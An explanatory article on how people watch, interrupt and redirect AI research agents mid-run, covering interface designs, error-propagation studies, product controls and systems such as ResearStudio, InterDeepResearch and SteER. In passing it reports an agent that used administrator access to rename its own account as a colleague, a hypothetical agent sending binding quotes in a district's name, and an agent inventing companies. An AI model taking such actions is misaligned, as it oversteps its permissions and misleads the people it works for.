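# Interactive Human Steering of AI Agents During Multi-Step Research Tasks

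## What does it mean to steer an AI agent during a research task?

A research agent is an AI system that carries out a research task in many steps, deciding for itself what to search for, read, calculate and write. It is built around a large language model, a program that generates text. Ordinary software runs the searches the model requests, opens web pages and files, and stores the notes. A person types a question and receives a report with citations minutes or hours later. The whole process, from request to final result, is called a run.

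Steering is any human input during a run that changes what the agent does next. The person might answer a question from the agent, edit its plan, send a correction while it reads sources, or tell it to stop. Some research agents allow all of these, and others allow none. Steering matters because a request of one or two sentences seldom contains everything the person wants, and an agent working alone for half an hour can do a lot of work on the wrong thing.

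### The research loop

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the work of deep research agents as a repeated cycle of planning, searching and summarising. Many agents also revise the plan between rounds, and the last step is to write the report.

The transport manager of a rural school district asks a research agent, "Are electric buses worth it for our district?" She doesn't mention that the school board has already decided to cut emissions, that she has money for twelve buses, or that the longest route crosses a mountain pass in January. She needs to know whether the buses can finish that route in the cold and what the chargers will cost.

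To plan its research, the agent has to interpret "worth it", and it takes the phrase to mean that the environmental benefit justifies the higher price. It lists purchase price, fuel, emissions, children's health and charging as topics, then searches for each and notes claims and sources. One note gives a driving range from a manufacturer's brochure, which holds only in mild weather. The searches turn up many studies of diesel exhaust and asthma, so the agent revises its plan to expand the health topic and drop charging. After several rounds it writes a draft, looks for gaps, searches once more and delivers the report. The report reads well and nearly all of it is true, but it doesn't answer the question the manager had.

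The steps need not come in a fixed order. *Interaction As Intelligence Part 1* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduces Deep Cognition, an experimental system in which the agent chooses as it goes between asking the user, searching the web, editing the report and finishing. *IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a pipeline for its tests that divides the same work among a planner, a supervisor, several researchers and a reporter, with one language model in all the roles.

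### Four designs

The designs differ in when the manager can act and what she knows by then. Suppose the run takes twenty minutes.

| Design | When she can act | What she knows by then | What she can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-shot | Minute 20, when the report arrives | The whole report | Only her next request |
| Questions or plan approval before the start | Minute 1 | The agent's questions or plan, and none of its findings | Topics, sources, emphasis, the reading of "worth it" |
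| Agent-initiated pause | When the agent asks, say at minute 8 | The question and the findings that come with it | Mainly the choice that the agent puts to her |
| User-initiated interruption | Any minute | Whatever the progress display shows | All remaining work, and the use of what the agent has already found |

*Single-shot.* *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026) formalizes this design. The state of a run includes, among other things, the task T, the user's information U, a history of events, the information the agent has gathered and its work products. Events update the last three, while T and U stay fixed throughout the run. In mid-2025, Ye and colleagues described the leading commercial systems as "input-wait-output" designs, in which users typically wait 5 to 30 minutes. With this design, the manager learns of the misreading at minute 20 and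 corrects it by starting a second run.

A user can steer an agent before the research starts by answering its questions or approving its plan. Google's documentation page *Gemini Deep Research agent* describes an agent that by default starts at once in the background. With a planning option switched on, it returns a proposed plan and waits. In the page's example, the user asks for research on Google's AI chips, sees the plan, requests less history and more comparison with competitors' hardware, and then approves. With this option, the bus manager would see "environmental benefit" at the top of the plan, find nothing about winter, and fix both in a minute.

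However, she cannot react to findings that do not yet exist. If the agent discovers at minute 8 that the depot's power supply limits the number of chargers, her priorities may change. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), which describes an agent that accepts messages during a run, makes the general argument that research tasks start out underspecified and become more specific as the agent works, so a plan that can be clarified only beforehand can hold the agent to "an obsolete interpretation". According to *An Interactive Paradigm for Deep Research* (Ai, Bursztyn and colleagues, 2026), most systems still settled the scope once and then ran without user input for a long time.

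In an *agent-initiated pause*, the agent stops mid-task to ask the person a question. The system that Ai and colleagues built treats research as a growing tree of sub-questions. At each branching point, it weighs the expected gain from asking against the burden of interrupting. If it pauses, the user picks which branches to pursue and can add new ones. At minute 8, the manager might choose charging over asthma and add a branch on cold weather. The weakness is that the agent decides when to pause, and an agent that has confidently misread "worth it" has little reason to ask what the manager means.

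In *user-initiated interruption*, the manager stops or redirects the agent without being asked. At minute 6 she notices the brochure's range figure and writes that she needs the range at fifteen degrees below zero. The agent must then keep the evidence that is still useful and treat the new message as the goal, which is harder than starting over. *SteerSearch* (2026) calls this "context-preserving target reassignment". In that study, models trained only on single, unchanging queries performed worse when the same questions arrived as a series of interruptions. This design also requires more of the person, who has to be watching and recognise the problem.

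Products combine these designs. By late 2026, OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* listed clarifying questions, an editable plan, a live view of progress, and the option to interrupt at any time.

### The origin in mixed-initiative interfaces

The question of whether the person or the program should act next is older than language models. In the 1990s, some interface researchers wanted software agents that would sense what a user was doing and act on their own, while others wanted better tools that left every action to the user. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed combining the two approaches and set out twelve principles for doing so. Several of these closely describe steering. A program that is unsure of the user's goal should be able to ask, while taking into account the risk of bothering the user needlessly. The user should be able to start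 or stop the automation directly, and both the user and the program should be able to refine the result.

Horvitz's test case was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook mail program. It examined each message the user opened, estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something, and then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Let g be the gain from acting when the user wants the service and c the loss from acting when the user does not. Acting is better than doing nothing when p × g exceeds (1 − p) × c, or equivalently when p is above c / (g + c). Asking typically gains less than a correct action and loses less than an unwanted one, so it is the best option when p is in a middle range. The thresholds between the options depend on circumstances. For example, when the user is concentrating on other work, an unwanted action does more harm,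 so p must be higher before the program acts.

When LookOut guessed wrong, the user still landed at roughly the right place in the calendar, with a field or two to correct. But a research agent that misinterprets "worth it" in its first minute may spend nineteen more minutes building on the mistake.

### Why early mistakes matter more in long runs

An agent's plan determines which pages it looks for, the pages determine what it notes, and the notes determine what it writes, so a mistake in the plan can carry through to the final report. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied 2,790 runs in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* and describe how agents reuse claims from earlier in a run as if they were established facts. Experts working with AI assistance marked at least one harmful error in 67.7% of the runs. They also found errors in 36.9% of the runs that ended successfully, so a correct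 final answer is weak evidence of a sound process.

Failed runs tend to go wrong early. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failures of multi-agent systems. In the 88 runs that formed the main part of the sample, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through. In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. An AI model made these annotations and no human checked them. Because the sample includes only failures, it also cannot show how often agents recover from an early error.

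Zhan and colleagues found that in Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to later errors occurred in the first third of the run. Such chains were rare, however. Across the five systems whose planning they could observe, fewer than 2% of planned actions were based on an earlier fabrication, even on tasks selected to provoke errors. One open-source system made a large share of its errors late in the run.

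Feng and colleagues tested how the timing of questions affects reports by letting agents ask them at only one stage of the work. A language model played the user and answered the questions. For both models compared, reports came closer to the target when agents asked during planning than during research or writing. Asking during planning scored higher than asking at the next-best stage by about half a point on a 100-point scale for one model and nearly five points for the other.

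To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a run has ten steps, each with a 5% chance of drifting from the user's intent, and a run that drifts stays off course unless a human corrects it. Without any correction, 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60% of runs, are still on course at the end. Suppose instead that a human checks each run after step five and repairs 80% of those that have drifted. Before the check, 77.4% of runs are on course and 22.6% have drifted. The check recovers 18.1 percentage points, which brings the total on course to 95.5%. After five more steps at the same risk, 0.955 × 0.774, or about 74%, are still on course.

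This assumes that the risk is the same at every step, that the steps are independent, that no agent recovers by itself, and that the check never harms a sound run. If the check also sent one in ten sound runs off course, the result would be about 68%, and more than 40% of the benefit would be lost.

A check after step two yields 65%, while one after step ten yields 92%, because a late check can catch every earlier drift. These percentages don't count rework. A drift at step one spoils two steps if it is found after step two, but the whole run if it is found after step ten. Early mistakes therefore matter more, even if they are no more likely than late ones, because more work depends on them.

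It is unclear how closely real agents follow this arithmetic. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula, a constant success rate per step raised to the number of steps, but their experiments show that the rate is not constant. They gave models a plan and all the necessary facts and had them keep a running sum. Accuracy fell as the task went on. It fell further when the record already contained mistakes, except in models that reason before answering. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents making production decisions, accuracy per step dropped from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) treats a constant risk as a baseline for measuring departures, and the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) similarly concludes that it is a useful null model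 but not an empirical law.

### Three purposes of steering

In the calculation, "drift" meant departing from the user's intent. People also steer agents for other reasons, and evidence that steering works for one reason does not show that it works for the others.

One purpose of steering is to tell the agent what the user wants. The manager's mountain pass is on no website, and the agent could not learn by searching more that she cares about it. When she tells the agent, she changes T or U in the formal terms above. Researchers measure success here by report alignment, meaning how closely a report covers what a particular user wanted. Alignment is separate from accuracy, and Feng and colleagues state that their alignment scores complement checks of factual correctness and citations. How much this kind of steering can help depends on how often agents misunderstand users. *How Far Are We from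 Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) classified agent failures and found that misunderstood requirements made up 10.55% of the total, about the same as shallow analysis at 11.09%.

Another purpose is to correct errors of fact or method. The brochure's range figure is wrong for January regardless of what the manager wants, and a better source could show it. The agent might have found that source on its own, and the manager might be mistaken when she objects. In *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026), a case study of agents doing research on chip-design software, one technical suggestion from the researchers led to a useful implementation and another brought no improvement. The researchers came to treat their own advice as a hypothesis to investigate.

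The remaining purpose is to prevent harmful actions. Suppose the bus agent lacks price data and starts requesting binding quotes from suppliers in the district's name. Correcting it afterwards is too late. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a real case in a simulated software company, where an agent had to contact a colleague named Alex Turner. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and waited through 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have changed the account's name back.

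Designers can also remove this danger without a human in the loop. OpenAI lets deep research read from a user's connected apps but not use their write functions during research. Tests on reading and writing tasks therefore provide little evidence about steering as a safeguard. In 92 of the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, no action touched a shared or outside system.

A single project can involve all three. The case study in *MatHarness* (2026), a system for research in materials science, lists human interventions that split the work into two papers, fixed a fault that killed a job each time it resumed, and barred the agent from ending processes on shared processors. The purposes can also conflict. In the chip-design study, four of the 16 selected interventions on one project cut back reviews and procedures that had crowded out the research. The researchers used these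 interventions to tell the agents how they wanted effort spent, but doing so removed some checks that might have caught an error.

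## How can a user watch, interrupt and redirect an agent that is already working?

The transport manager's message at minute 6, asking for the buses' range in the cold, improves the report only if several things go right. The display must have shown her the note with the brochure's figure. The software must pass her message to the language model while the research is still going on, and keep the earlier work. The agent must then work out which of its notes and conclusions still hold. Systems differ on each of these points, and a text box that accepts typing during a run doesn't guarantee any of them.

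### How a message reaches a working agent

An agent alternates between model calls and tool calls. In a model call, the software sends the language model the conversation so far, including the request, the plan and earlier search results. The model returns either text for the user or a request to use a tool, such as a web search. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. Developers call everything from the user's message to the agent's answer a turn. A twenty-minute research run can be a single turn with dozens of calls.

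The model cannot take in new text in the middle of a call, so a user's message has to wait for a gap between calls. GitHub documents two modes for sending such a message in its Copilot SDK, a toolkit for developers building programs on its Copilot agent. In "immediate" mode, the software inserts the message just before the next model call of the current turn. If the agent has already begun a tool call, that call finishes first. In "enqueue" mode, the message waits until the whole turn is over and then starts a new turn. An immediate message that arrives too late for the current turn moves to the front of the queue.

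A research agent reads a queued message only after it finishes its run, so the message can't steer that run. Queueing is GitHub's default. If the developer of the bus agent had kept that default, the manager would have received a report with the brochure's figure at minute 20, and the agent would have turned to her correction only after that.

The user can also abort, which ends the turn. GitHub suggests this for large changes of direction, since many steering messages in quick succession can degrade the agent's work. In Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, pressing cancel while a steering message is waiting makes the agent drop its current work and act on the message. Of these options, only a stop command ends the current work at once, though it can fail.

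| Choice | When the agent reads the message | What happens to the current work | When the bus manager might use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer the current work | Before the next model call | It continues with the message added | "Use the range at fifteen below zero" |
| Queue | After the turn ends | It finishes unchanged | "Then write a one-page summary for the board" |
| Abort | At the start of a new turn, if she sends one | It stops | "We are not buying buses after all, look at leasing" |

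Other developers' tools follow the same pattern. Kiro delivers a steering message at the next "safe point", without interrupting an action in progress, and combines waiting messages into one. Trigger.dev, a service for running agents, holds messages for the next turn unless the developer chooses to insert them between tool calls. Much of this documentation concerns programming, where the user often sees a mistake in a file within seconds. A research agent runs the same loop, but a mistaken assumption is harder to spot in a stream of page titles.

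The manager's correction also ranks below the developer's instructions to the model. *Introducing mid-conversation instructions in the Gemini API* (Nguyen and Kyme, 3 December 2026) announced a way for developers to change those instructions, and the agent's tools, during a session. According to Newsroom America's *Gemini API Lets Developers Change the Rules Mid-Conversation Without Breaking the Cache* (2026), the new instructions take precedence over user messages. Developers previously had to either send changed rules as user messages, which users could imitate, or rewrite the original instructions, which forced the model to process the entire conversation again. If the district's computing department had limited the bus agent to approved websites, the manager could not lift that limit through the chat, but the department could now lift it during a session.

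### What the system saves and what it repeats

An agent can stop and continue later only if the software has saved its state. In LangGraph, a widely used library for building agents, a developer writes the agent as a graph of nodes, each containing the code for one part of the work. LangChain, the company behind the library, explains that the developer can place a function called `interrupt` anywhere inside a node. When the program reaches it, the software saves the state, shows the person a question or a draft, and waits indefinitely. The developer decides where these pauses can occur, so the function is more like a pause initiated by the agent than a stop button, though both depend on saved state.

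When the person answers, LangGraph keeps the results of earlier nodes but reruns the interrupted node from its beginning. If that node had only read a web page before the pause, rerunning it takes a little extra time. If the node had requested a quote from a bus supplier and then asked the manager to approve the next step, the supplier would get the same request twice. LangChain therefore advises developers to put such actions after the pause, move them to a separate node, or write them so that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. It also warns against a node that keeps asking until it gets a valid answer, because each new answer makes the software replay every earlier round.

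The outside world can change during a pause too. If the manager answers the next morning, after the supplier has changed its prices, the restored state would still contain yesterday's figure. LangChain advises reading prices, stock levels and policies again before acting on them.

Saved states also let a person return an agent to an earlier point. *Tutorial*, by the database company Aerospike, shows how to list a LangGraph agent's saved states, return to one that already contains the expensive preparatory work, and branch off from there. In the bus example, the manager could return to the moment before the agent revised its plan and dropped charging. This would remove the later asthma searches from the agent's working record, whereas a message sent at minute 8 would leave them there.

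However, the stored notes may no longer all be correct or relevant. After the manager's correction, the purchase prices remain valid, and the asthma studies are still true but no longer matter much. The range figure needs replacing, as does any calculation that used it, such as how many buses the longest route requires. An inserted message does not mark the old figure as withdrawn, so the agent has both in its conversation and must work out what the correction changes. The SteerSearch study found this skill weaker in models trained on unchanging queries. Two research prototypes offer the person more than a message box.

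### ResearStudio and the editable plan

*ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) presents an open-source research agent that shares its workspace with the user. One language model, the Planner, divides a request into steps, and another, the Executor, carries them out by searching, reading documents and running code. The plan is an ordinary text file, TODO.md, which the user sees in the browser next to a log of the agent's actions, the other files and an editor. A connection that stays open for the whole task streams every action, tool call and file change to this page as it happens.

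When the user presses pause, the server holds back all calls to the language models, so the agent can decide nothing more until the user resumes. During the pause, the user can rewrite the plan, correct a script, change a data file or run commands in the terminal. When the user saves a file, the server puts the new version into the workspace and notifies the Executor. After the user resumes, the agent works with the changed files. The system also records successive versions, so the user can restore an earlier one or start a branch to try an alternative.

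Yang and Weng describe a user who sees the agent writing faulty code, pauses the agent before the error occurs, corrects the script and lets it continue. The user sees scripts before they run and search results as a list, and can accept or reject individual results or ask for a deeper reading. A typical run takes about 25 steps in 20 minutes, or about 48 seconds per step, so a user who wants to inspect each step will need to pause often.

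The bus manager could open TODO.md at minute 6, add a line on cold-weather range, put charging back and delete most of the health topics. Editing the plan is more precise than sending a message, since she sets the tasks herself instead of relying on the model to interpret her sentence. It is also more work, because she has to understand the plan and still has to find the brochure's figure in the notes and correct it there.

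Yang and Weng tested the system on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and several uses of tools. An answer counts only if it matches the reference exactly after minor normalisation. No human intervened in these runs, so they can't demonstrate that "collaboration enhances, rather than sacrifices, capability", as the paper claims in its list of contributions. The runs do show that an agent with pausing and editing built in can still score about as well alone as the leading agents of 2025. Yang and Weng acknowledge that they have not measured the practical benefit of human involvement, which they say depends heavily on the user's expertise. Because constant monitoring is tiring, they propose automatic alerts for likely errors.

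Even the scores without human help are uncertain, because the paper gives two sets. The average is 69.70% in the results table, with 70.93% on the middle level of difficulty and 53.85% on the hardest. In the text, the average is 70.91%, with 69.77% and 61.54% on the same levels. ResearStudio ties with A-World, an agent from Ant Group, if the table is correct, and leads it by 1.2 points if the text is. The two averages differ by two correct answers out of the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set. Yang and Weng also name two models as the Executor in this test, o3 in one passage and o4-mini in another, so the scores may come from two configurations.

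### InterDeepResearch and the traceable record

The second prototype, described in *InterDeepResearch* (Pan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), began with complaints about existing products. Eight frequent users of research agents, two of whom had helped develop such systems, each brought a task in which they wanted to take an active part. They ran it in a product of their choice and said aloud when and how they would have stepped in.

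Participants complained that they could not see what the agent was doing. A user of OpenAI's deep research could see that it was searching or reading a page, but not what it was searching for or reading. Several people could not tell how far the research had come or how one step depended on another. They also could not correct a run that was going wrong. One participant could "only watch helplessly" as the agent moved away from what they had wanted, and had to wait for the end before sending a follow-up, which started another long run. Participants also found it laborious to trace a statement in the finished report to its source and then to the relevant passage.

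InterDeepResearch answers these complaints with a record of the research on three levels. The lowest level contains the information itself, meaning the user's messages, lists of search results, web pages and the notes that the agent writes from them. The middle level contains the actions that produced the information. Pan and colleagues write the next action as

a(t+1) = f(A(t), I(t)),

where A(t) is the list of actions so far, I(t) is the information gathered so far, and f is the decision of either the agent or the user. An interruption is thus one more action in the same sequence, and what the user writes becomes part of the information on which later actions draw. In the formal account of the single-shot design, by contrast, the user's information stays fixed for the whole run. The top level groups actions into sessions. A session ends when the user sends a message or interrupts, when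 the agent finishes, or when the agent summarises its progress, which it must do after a preset number of rounds.

This grouping determines what text remains in the model's context after an interruption. Language models work less well as irrelevant text accumulates, so the software trims the record. Once the agent has written a note, the software replaces the full text of the pages and search results behind it with a pointer. When a new session begins, the software shortens everything except the information from the actions that mark the session boundaries. Under these rules, the manager's interruption would start a new session. The agent's last summary and her message would stay in the context, while the brochure would remain in storage. If her new question depended on a detail missing from the summary, the agent would have to fetch that detail again.

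The screen shows the research steps in order in a chat column, their dependencies in a graph, and their content on cards. Each node in the graph is an action. Dashed lines connect an action to the next one in time, and solid lines connect it to the actions whose information it used. The user can mark a sentence and click "Trace". A separate agent then follows the solid lines backward, checks whether the earlier information supports the sentence, and repeats the search from each piece of evidence until it reaches the original page. For the bus manager, the trace from the range figure would end at the brochure. To correct the figure, she would also need to trace forward from the brochure to every conclusion that rests on it. The graph contains the links for this, but the tracing function that Pan and colleagues describe runs only backward.

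They illustrate the system with a scenario of their own, not a session from the user study. Alice, a headhunter, wants the profiles of Chinese founders in the winter 2026 group of Y Combinator, a programme for startups. She traces one name and finds that the agent is collecting companies from scattered websites. She presses stop and tells it to look first for a complete list, which it finds. Later she notices that many pages return "file not found". She opens the failed actions, compares the names with the list and discovers that the agent has invented some of the companies. She stops it again, attaches the original list to her message and tells the agent to keep to it.

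Alice's first correction improved the method, and she made it because she knew from experience that such lists usually exist. Her second corrected a factual error, and to make it she had to notice a pattern of failures, open individual actions and check a list by hand. A less attentive user would have received a report with gaps in it.

Pan and colleagues tested the agent without user intervention on two search benchmarks and reported results competitive with leading systems. In a separate study, 15 frequent users of research agents took a guided tour of the system, worked on a task from a prepared pool and then on one of their own, and filled in a questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5.

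| What the participants rated | Mean |
|---|---|
| Seeing the agent's research process | 4.80 |
| Dependency graph | 4.60 |
| Satisfaction with the research result | 4.47 |
| Steering the direction of the research | 4.40 |
| Tracing a claim back to its evidence | 4.33 |
| Finding things in the research record | 4.27 |
| Jumping between the linked views | 4.07 |

The text of the paper reports an average rating of 4.7 for the dependency graph, but six ratings of 4 and nine of 5 average 4.60. Participants were divided on the linked views, since some worked almost entirely in the graph and had little use for them. Three participants found tracing too slow. A follow-up message can add a correction, but the mistaken text stays in the context. One participant wanted to delete parts of the earlier context, and another wanted to edit earlier information directly, as ResearStudio allows with its files.

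The participants liked the system, but their ratings provide little evidence about whether interrupting improves research. No group did the same tasks with another product or without the ability to interrupt. Participants compared the system with their memory of other tools, and nobody measured how accurate the reports were or how long they took. One participant came to trust the agent while working with it and so felt confident that the report was truthful, but the study could not establish whether that confidence was justified. Pan and colleagues call InterDeepResearch the first interactive deep research system, although ResearStudio, Deep Cognition and Microsoft's Magentic-UI, an agent interface with an editable plan, had all appeared in 2025.

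### What commercial products allowed in late 2026

Papers from 2025 say that users cannot intervene in the commercial products during a run. Yang and Weng, for instance, found no way to adjust content in real time in xAI's Grok DeepSearch or in the research agents from OpenAI, Google and Kimi. Company pages from 2026 show that this is out of date for OpenAI but still largely accurate for Google.

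OpenAI made the change in two stages. On 5 November 2025, it announced that users could add context to a long-running query without restarting it, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Adds Real-Time Query Interrupt and Context Update for GPT-5 Pro*. TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback* describes the control as an "Update" button in the sidebar, intended for deep research among other uses. On 10 February 2026, a redesign added an editable plan and a progress view from which users could change direction, according to OpenAI's release notes, reproduced in Devicebase's *Updates to deep research* (2026). Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-5.2 and real-time controls* overlooks the November button when it reports that users had not been able to change a request once the work had begun.

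By late November 2026, the user could also change the agent's permitted sources during a run, so the bus manager could limit it to test results from transit agencies as soon as she saw the brochure. OpenAI's help page doesn't explain whether the agent finishes a search before acting on her message, or what it does with notes from a source she has excluded. By then, OpenAI also attached a history of the agent's activity to each finished report.

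Google's research agent offers control before the run and after it.

| Product | Before the run | During the run | After the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT deep research | Edit the plan, choose sources | Follow progress, change the focus or the sources | Read the activity history, ask further questions |
| Gemini app | Edit the plan, choose sources | Wait, or leave and receive a notification | Open, share or export the report |
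| Gemini API, for developers | Refine and approve a plan, if the developer switches this on | Read summaries of the agent's reasoning, cancel | Ask follow-up questions |
| Google Cloud, for companies | Specify the format in the request | Read summaries of the agent's reasoning | Start a new task |

The row for the Gemini app is based on Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* as it stood in January 2026, so Google may have added controls since then. The evidence for the developer version is firmer. Google's *Background execution*, from August 2026, states that sending a follow-up message during a run returns an error, so the developer has to wait until the run is complete. Google streams summaries of the agent's reasoning only if the developer asks for them. Otherwise, the stream may contain only the final result.

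The version for companies is even more restricted. It accepts a single request and no follow-up messages, according to Google Cloud's *Use the Gemini Deep Research Agent*. The page also advertises "high steerability", but this means that users can specify the report's tone, structure and tables in the first prompt, not that they can redirect a run.

If the manager used an app built on Google's developer version, she could cancel at minute 6 and start again with a better request. Google accepts follow-ups only to completed runs, so the new run would probably start without the old one's notes. Google estimated in May 2026 that a typical task costs one to three dollars and that most finish within 20 minutes, so restarting an early run costs little. Restarting becomes expensive when the agent has been working for half an hour and the manager wants to change one assumption but keep everything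 else.

Kimi, the assistant of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also runs its research in the background, usually for 10 to 25 minutes. Kimi's *Deep Research stuck or not returning results* advises users to refresh a page that appears frozen and not to click "Stop generating". A user cannot tell from a frozen page whether the agent is stuck or still working, and clicking the button may end a run that was about to finish.

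## How does an agent decide when to stop and ask?

Stop buttons and editable plans help only a person who is watching. If the transport manager goes to a meeting while the bus agent works, the agent has to recognize when it needs her input and choose between asking and guessing. A wrong guess wastes any work the agent builds on it. An unwanted question interrupts her meeting and can also delay the research. If the agent stops to ask at minute 4 and she sees the question at minute 50, the run sits idle for 46 minutes.

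Suppose there is a 30% chance that the agent has misread "worth it", and that a misreading would waste 12 minutes of work. Guessing then wastes 3.6 minutes on average, so asking is better if it takes less time than that. The agent has to estimate the 30% itself and weigh the manager's time against its own. Both are hard, and the agent may see no sign that it has misread anything.

### How SteER builds its research tree

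SteER, a system Ai and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses a formula to decide when to stop and ask, so readers can inspect the assumptions behind that decision.

SteER organizes research as a tree with the user's request at the root. Each node below it stores a sub-question and the agent's findings. At each node, a language model proposes five to eight follow-up questions, rates its confidence in each from 0 to 1, and adds a "wild-card" question from outside the user's known interests. The software keeps the question with the highest confidence, then repeatedly adds the one least similar to those it has already kept. Without this step, the bus agent might offer three versions of the same question about diesel exhaust.

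In the tests, SteER kept three questions per node and went three levels deep. If it pauses, the user chooses from one-sentence summaries of the questions; otherwise, it researches all three.

SteER also keeps a written model of the user. A language model reads the request and a one-sentence description of the user, then infers a checklist of what that user would expect in the report. After each answer, it adds what it has learned. The checklist influences which questions the agent proposes, how it scores them and what it writes. If the manager picks charging over asthma and adds winter range, both go on her list. But the update has no step for removing items, and Ai and colleagues acknowledge that SteER does not explicitly resolve conflicts between earlier and later answers.

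### The pause rule

SteER pauses when

G > C0 × (1 + p / T).

G is the expected gain from pausing. C0 is the base cost of an interruption, which the designer sets between 0 and 1. The branches directly under the tree's root are its directions. For the agent's current direction, p is the number of earlier pauses and T is the number the user will tolerate. SteER divides the user's total tolerance evenly among the directions, so a total of three pauses across three directions gives T = 1.

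To calculate G, SteER compares two outcomes. Without a pause, the agent researches every branch and gets their total utility minus their total cost. With a pause, it researches only the branches that it expects the user to keep. The difference depends only on the branches it expects her to drop:

G = sum over dropped branches of (cost − utility).

Suppose the agent is researching how to run the buses and has three branches, with invented scores. The branch on charger prices has a utility of 0.9, and those on battery recycling and the history of electric buses have 0.2 each. Each branch has a cost of 0.7. If the agent expects the manager to drop the two weak branches, G is (0.7 − 0.2) + (0.7 − 0.2) = 1.0. With C0 at 0.7 and T at 1, the first pause in this direction has a cost of 0.7, which is below G, so the agent asks. If the same situation arises again in this direction, the cost of a pause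 is 0.7 × (1 + 1/1) = 1.4, which is above G, so the agent carries on.

A branch's utility is the expected improvement in how well the research covers the checklist, plus half of a bonus for topics the agent has neglected and half of a score for new information. Its cost is n / (n + 1), where n is the number of nodes it would still grow into. In a tree that splits three ways, the cost is 0.93 for a branch that would grow into 13 nodes, 0.8 for one of four nodes and 0.5 for a single final node. Dropping a branch gains its cost minus its utility, so dropping two branches with a utility of 0.2 each gains 1.46 near the top of the tree, 1.2 in the middle and 0.6 at the bottom. The gain at the bottom is too small to justify even a first pause, which has a threshold of C0 = 0.7. The rule therefore makes early questions more likely, which is consistent with Feng and colleagues' finding that questions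 helped most during planning.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula for G omits the value of anything the user might add. Winter range is not among the three branches, so if the manager types it in, G does not include the most useful result of the pause.

G also compares pausing only with researching everything. An agent that already expects two branches to take more effort than they are worth could drop them and save the same effort without asking. A question is valuable when the answer might differ from what the agent expects, for instance because the school board has asked about battery recycling, but G has no term for that possibility.

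Low confidence makes SteER less likely to ask. To predict which branches the user will drop, it puts a margin above and below each branch's utility, equal to (1 − confidence) × (highest utility − lowest utility). It expects her to drop a branch only if that branch's upper limit is below another branch's lower limit. With a confidence of 0.9 in all three bus branches, the margin is 0.07. Charger prices score at least 0.83 and the other two branches at most 0.27, so SteER expects her to drop those two. With a confidence of 0.4, the margin grows to 0.42. Charger prices could then score as low as 0.48 and the others as high as 0.62, so SteER expects her to keep all three. G therefore falls to zero, and the agent doesn't ask.

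SteER never pauses at a node where all the confidence ratings are equal and no higher than 0.5, or where all the branches have the same utility. In both cases the agent cannot tell which branch matters, and a person's choice might help a great deal.

Ai and colleagues describe the alignment part of the utility as a prediction, but they calculate it from the branch's own notes, so it is unclear how much of a branch the agent researches before deciding whether to ask about it.

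### SteER against agents that knew the user's profile

Ai and colleagues tested SteER on 200 queries paired with invented users. For each user, a language model wrote a profile and a checklist of five to eight things this person would want in the report. A simulated user with access to both chose among SteER's branches and could add one new question at a pause. A separate model, GPT-4.1 mini, then gave the report 0, 1 or 2 points for each item on the checklist. The alignment score is the percentage of possible points the report earned.

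SteER and two open-source agents ran on GPT-4o, while OpenAI's research agent used its own model. Unlike SteER, the other agents could not ask questions during the run, but some versions received information about the user in advance.

| System | Question only | First sentence of the profile | "Full persona" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | 66.63 | 74.59 | 79.48 |
| Open Deep Research | 62.74 | 69.79 | 77.20 |
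| OpenAI o4-mini-deep-research | not tested | 72.73 | 75.72 |
| SteER, with pauses | not tested | 85.70 | not tested |

SteER leads the best alternative by 6.2 points. The abstract's larger figure, "up to 22.80%", is a relative gain over Open Deep Research when that system was given one sentence about the user. Simply giving GPT-Researcher the full user persona raised its score by almost 13 points, about twice SteER's 6.2-point lead.

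SteER scored 86.45 on focus, the share of a report's key points that matched the checklist, and the next best system scored 86.10. OpenAI's agent scored slightly higher than SteER on depth (89.10 to 88.67) and led by more on insight (86.74 to 83.04).

The significance of SteER's alignment lead depends on whether the "full persona" given to the other agents included the checklist that the judge used, which the paper leaves unclear. Ai and colleagues define a persona as the profile together with the checklist, which implies that it did. But they describe the shorter version as the first sentence of the profile text, which suggests that the full version was the whole profile text without the checklist. If the other agents did not have the checklist, SteER had an advantage, because its simulated user could see the checklist when choosing branches. If they did have it, SteER covered more of the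 checklist than agents that had read it from the start, which would be a much stronger result.

The experiments also did not test a version of SteER that never pauses, so they cannot separate the benefit of asking from the benefits of the tree and the user model. Varying C0 gives indirect evidence. With C0 at zero, SteER paused about ten times in a typical run, compared with fewer than twice at 0.8 or above. Alignment generally fell as pauses became rarer, with a local peak around 0.7, the value used for the main results.

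For comparison, Ai and colleagues had a language model decide at each node whether to pause, and it far exceeded the budget of three pauses. However, its instructions listed two reasons to pause and none to proceed, and did not mention that interruptions burden the user. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave if told about that burden.

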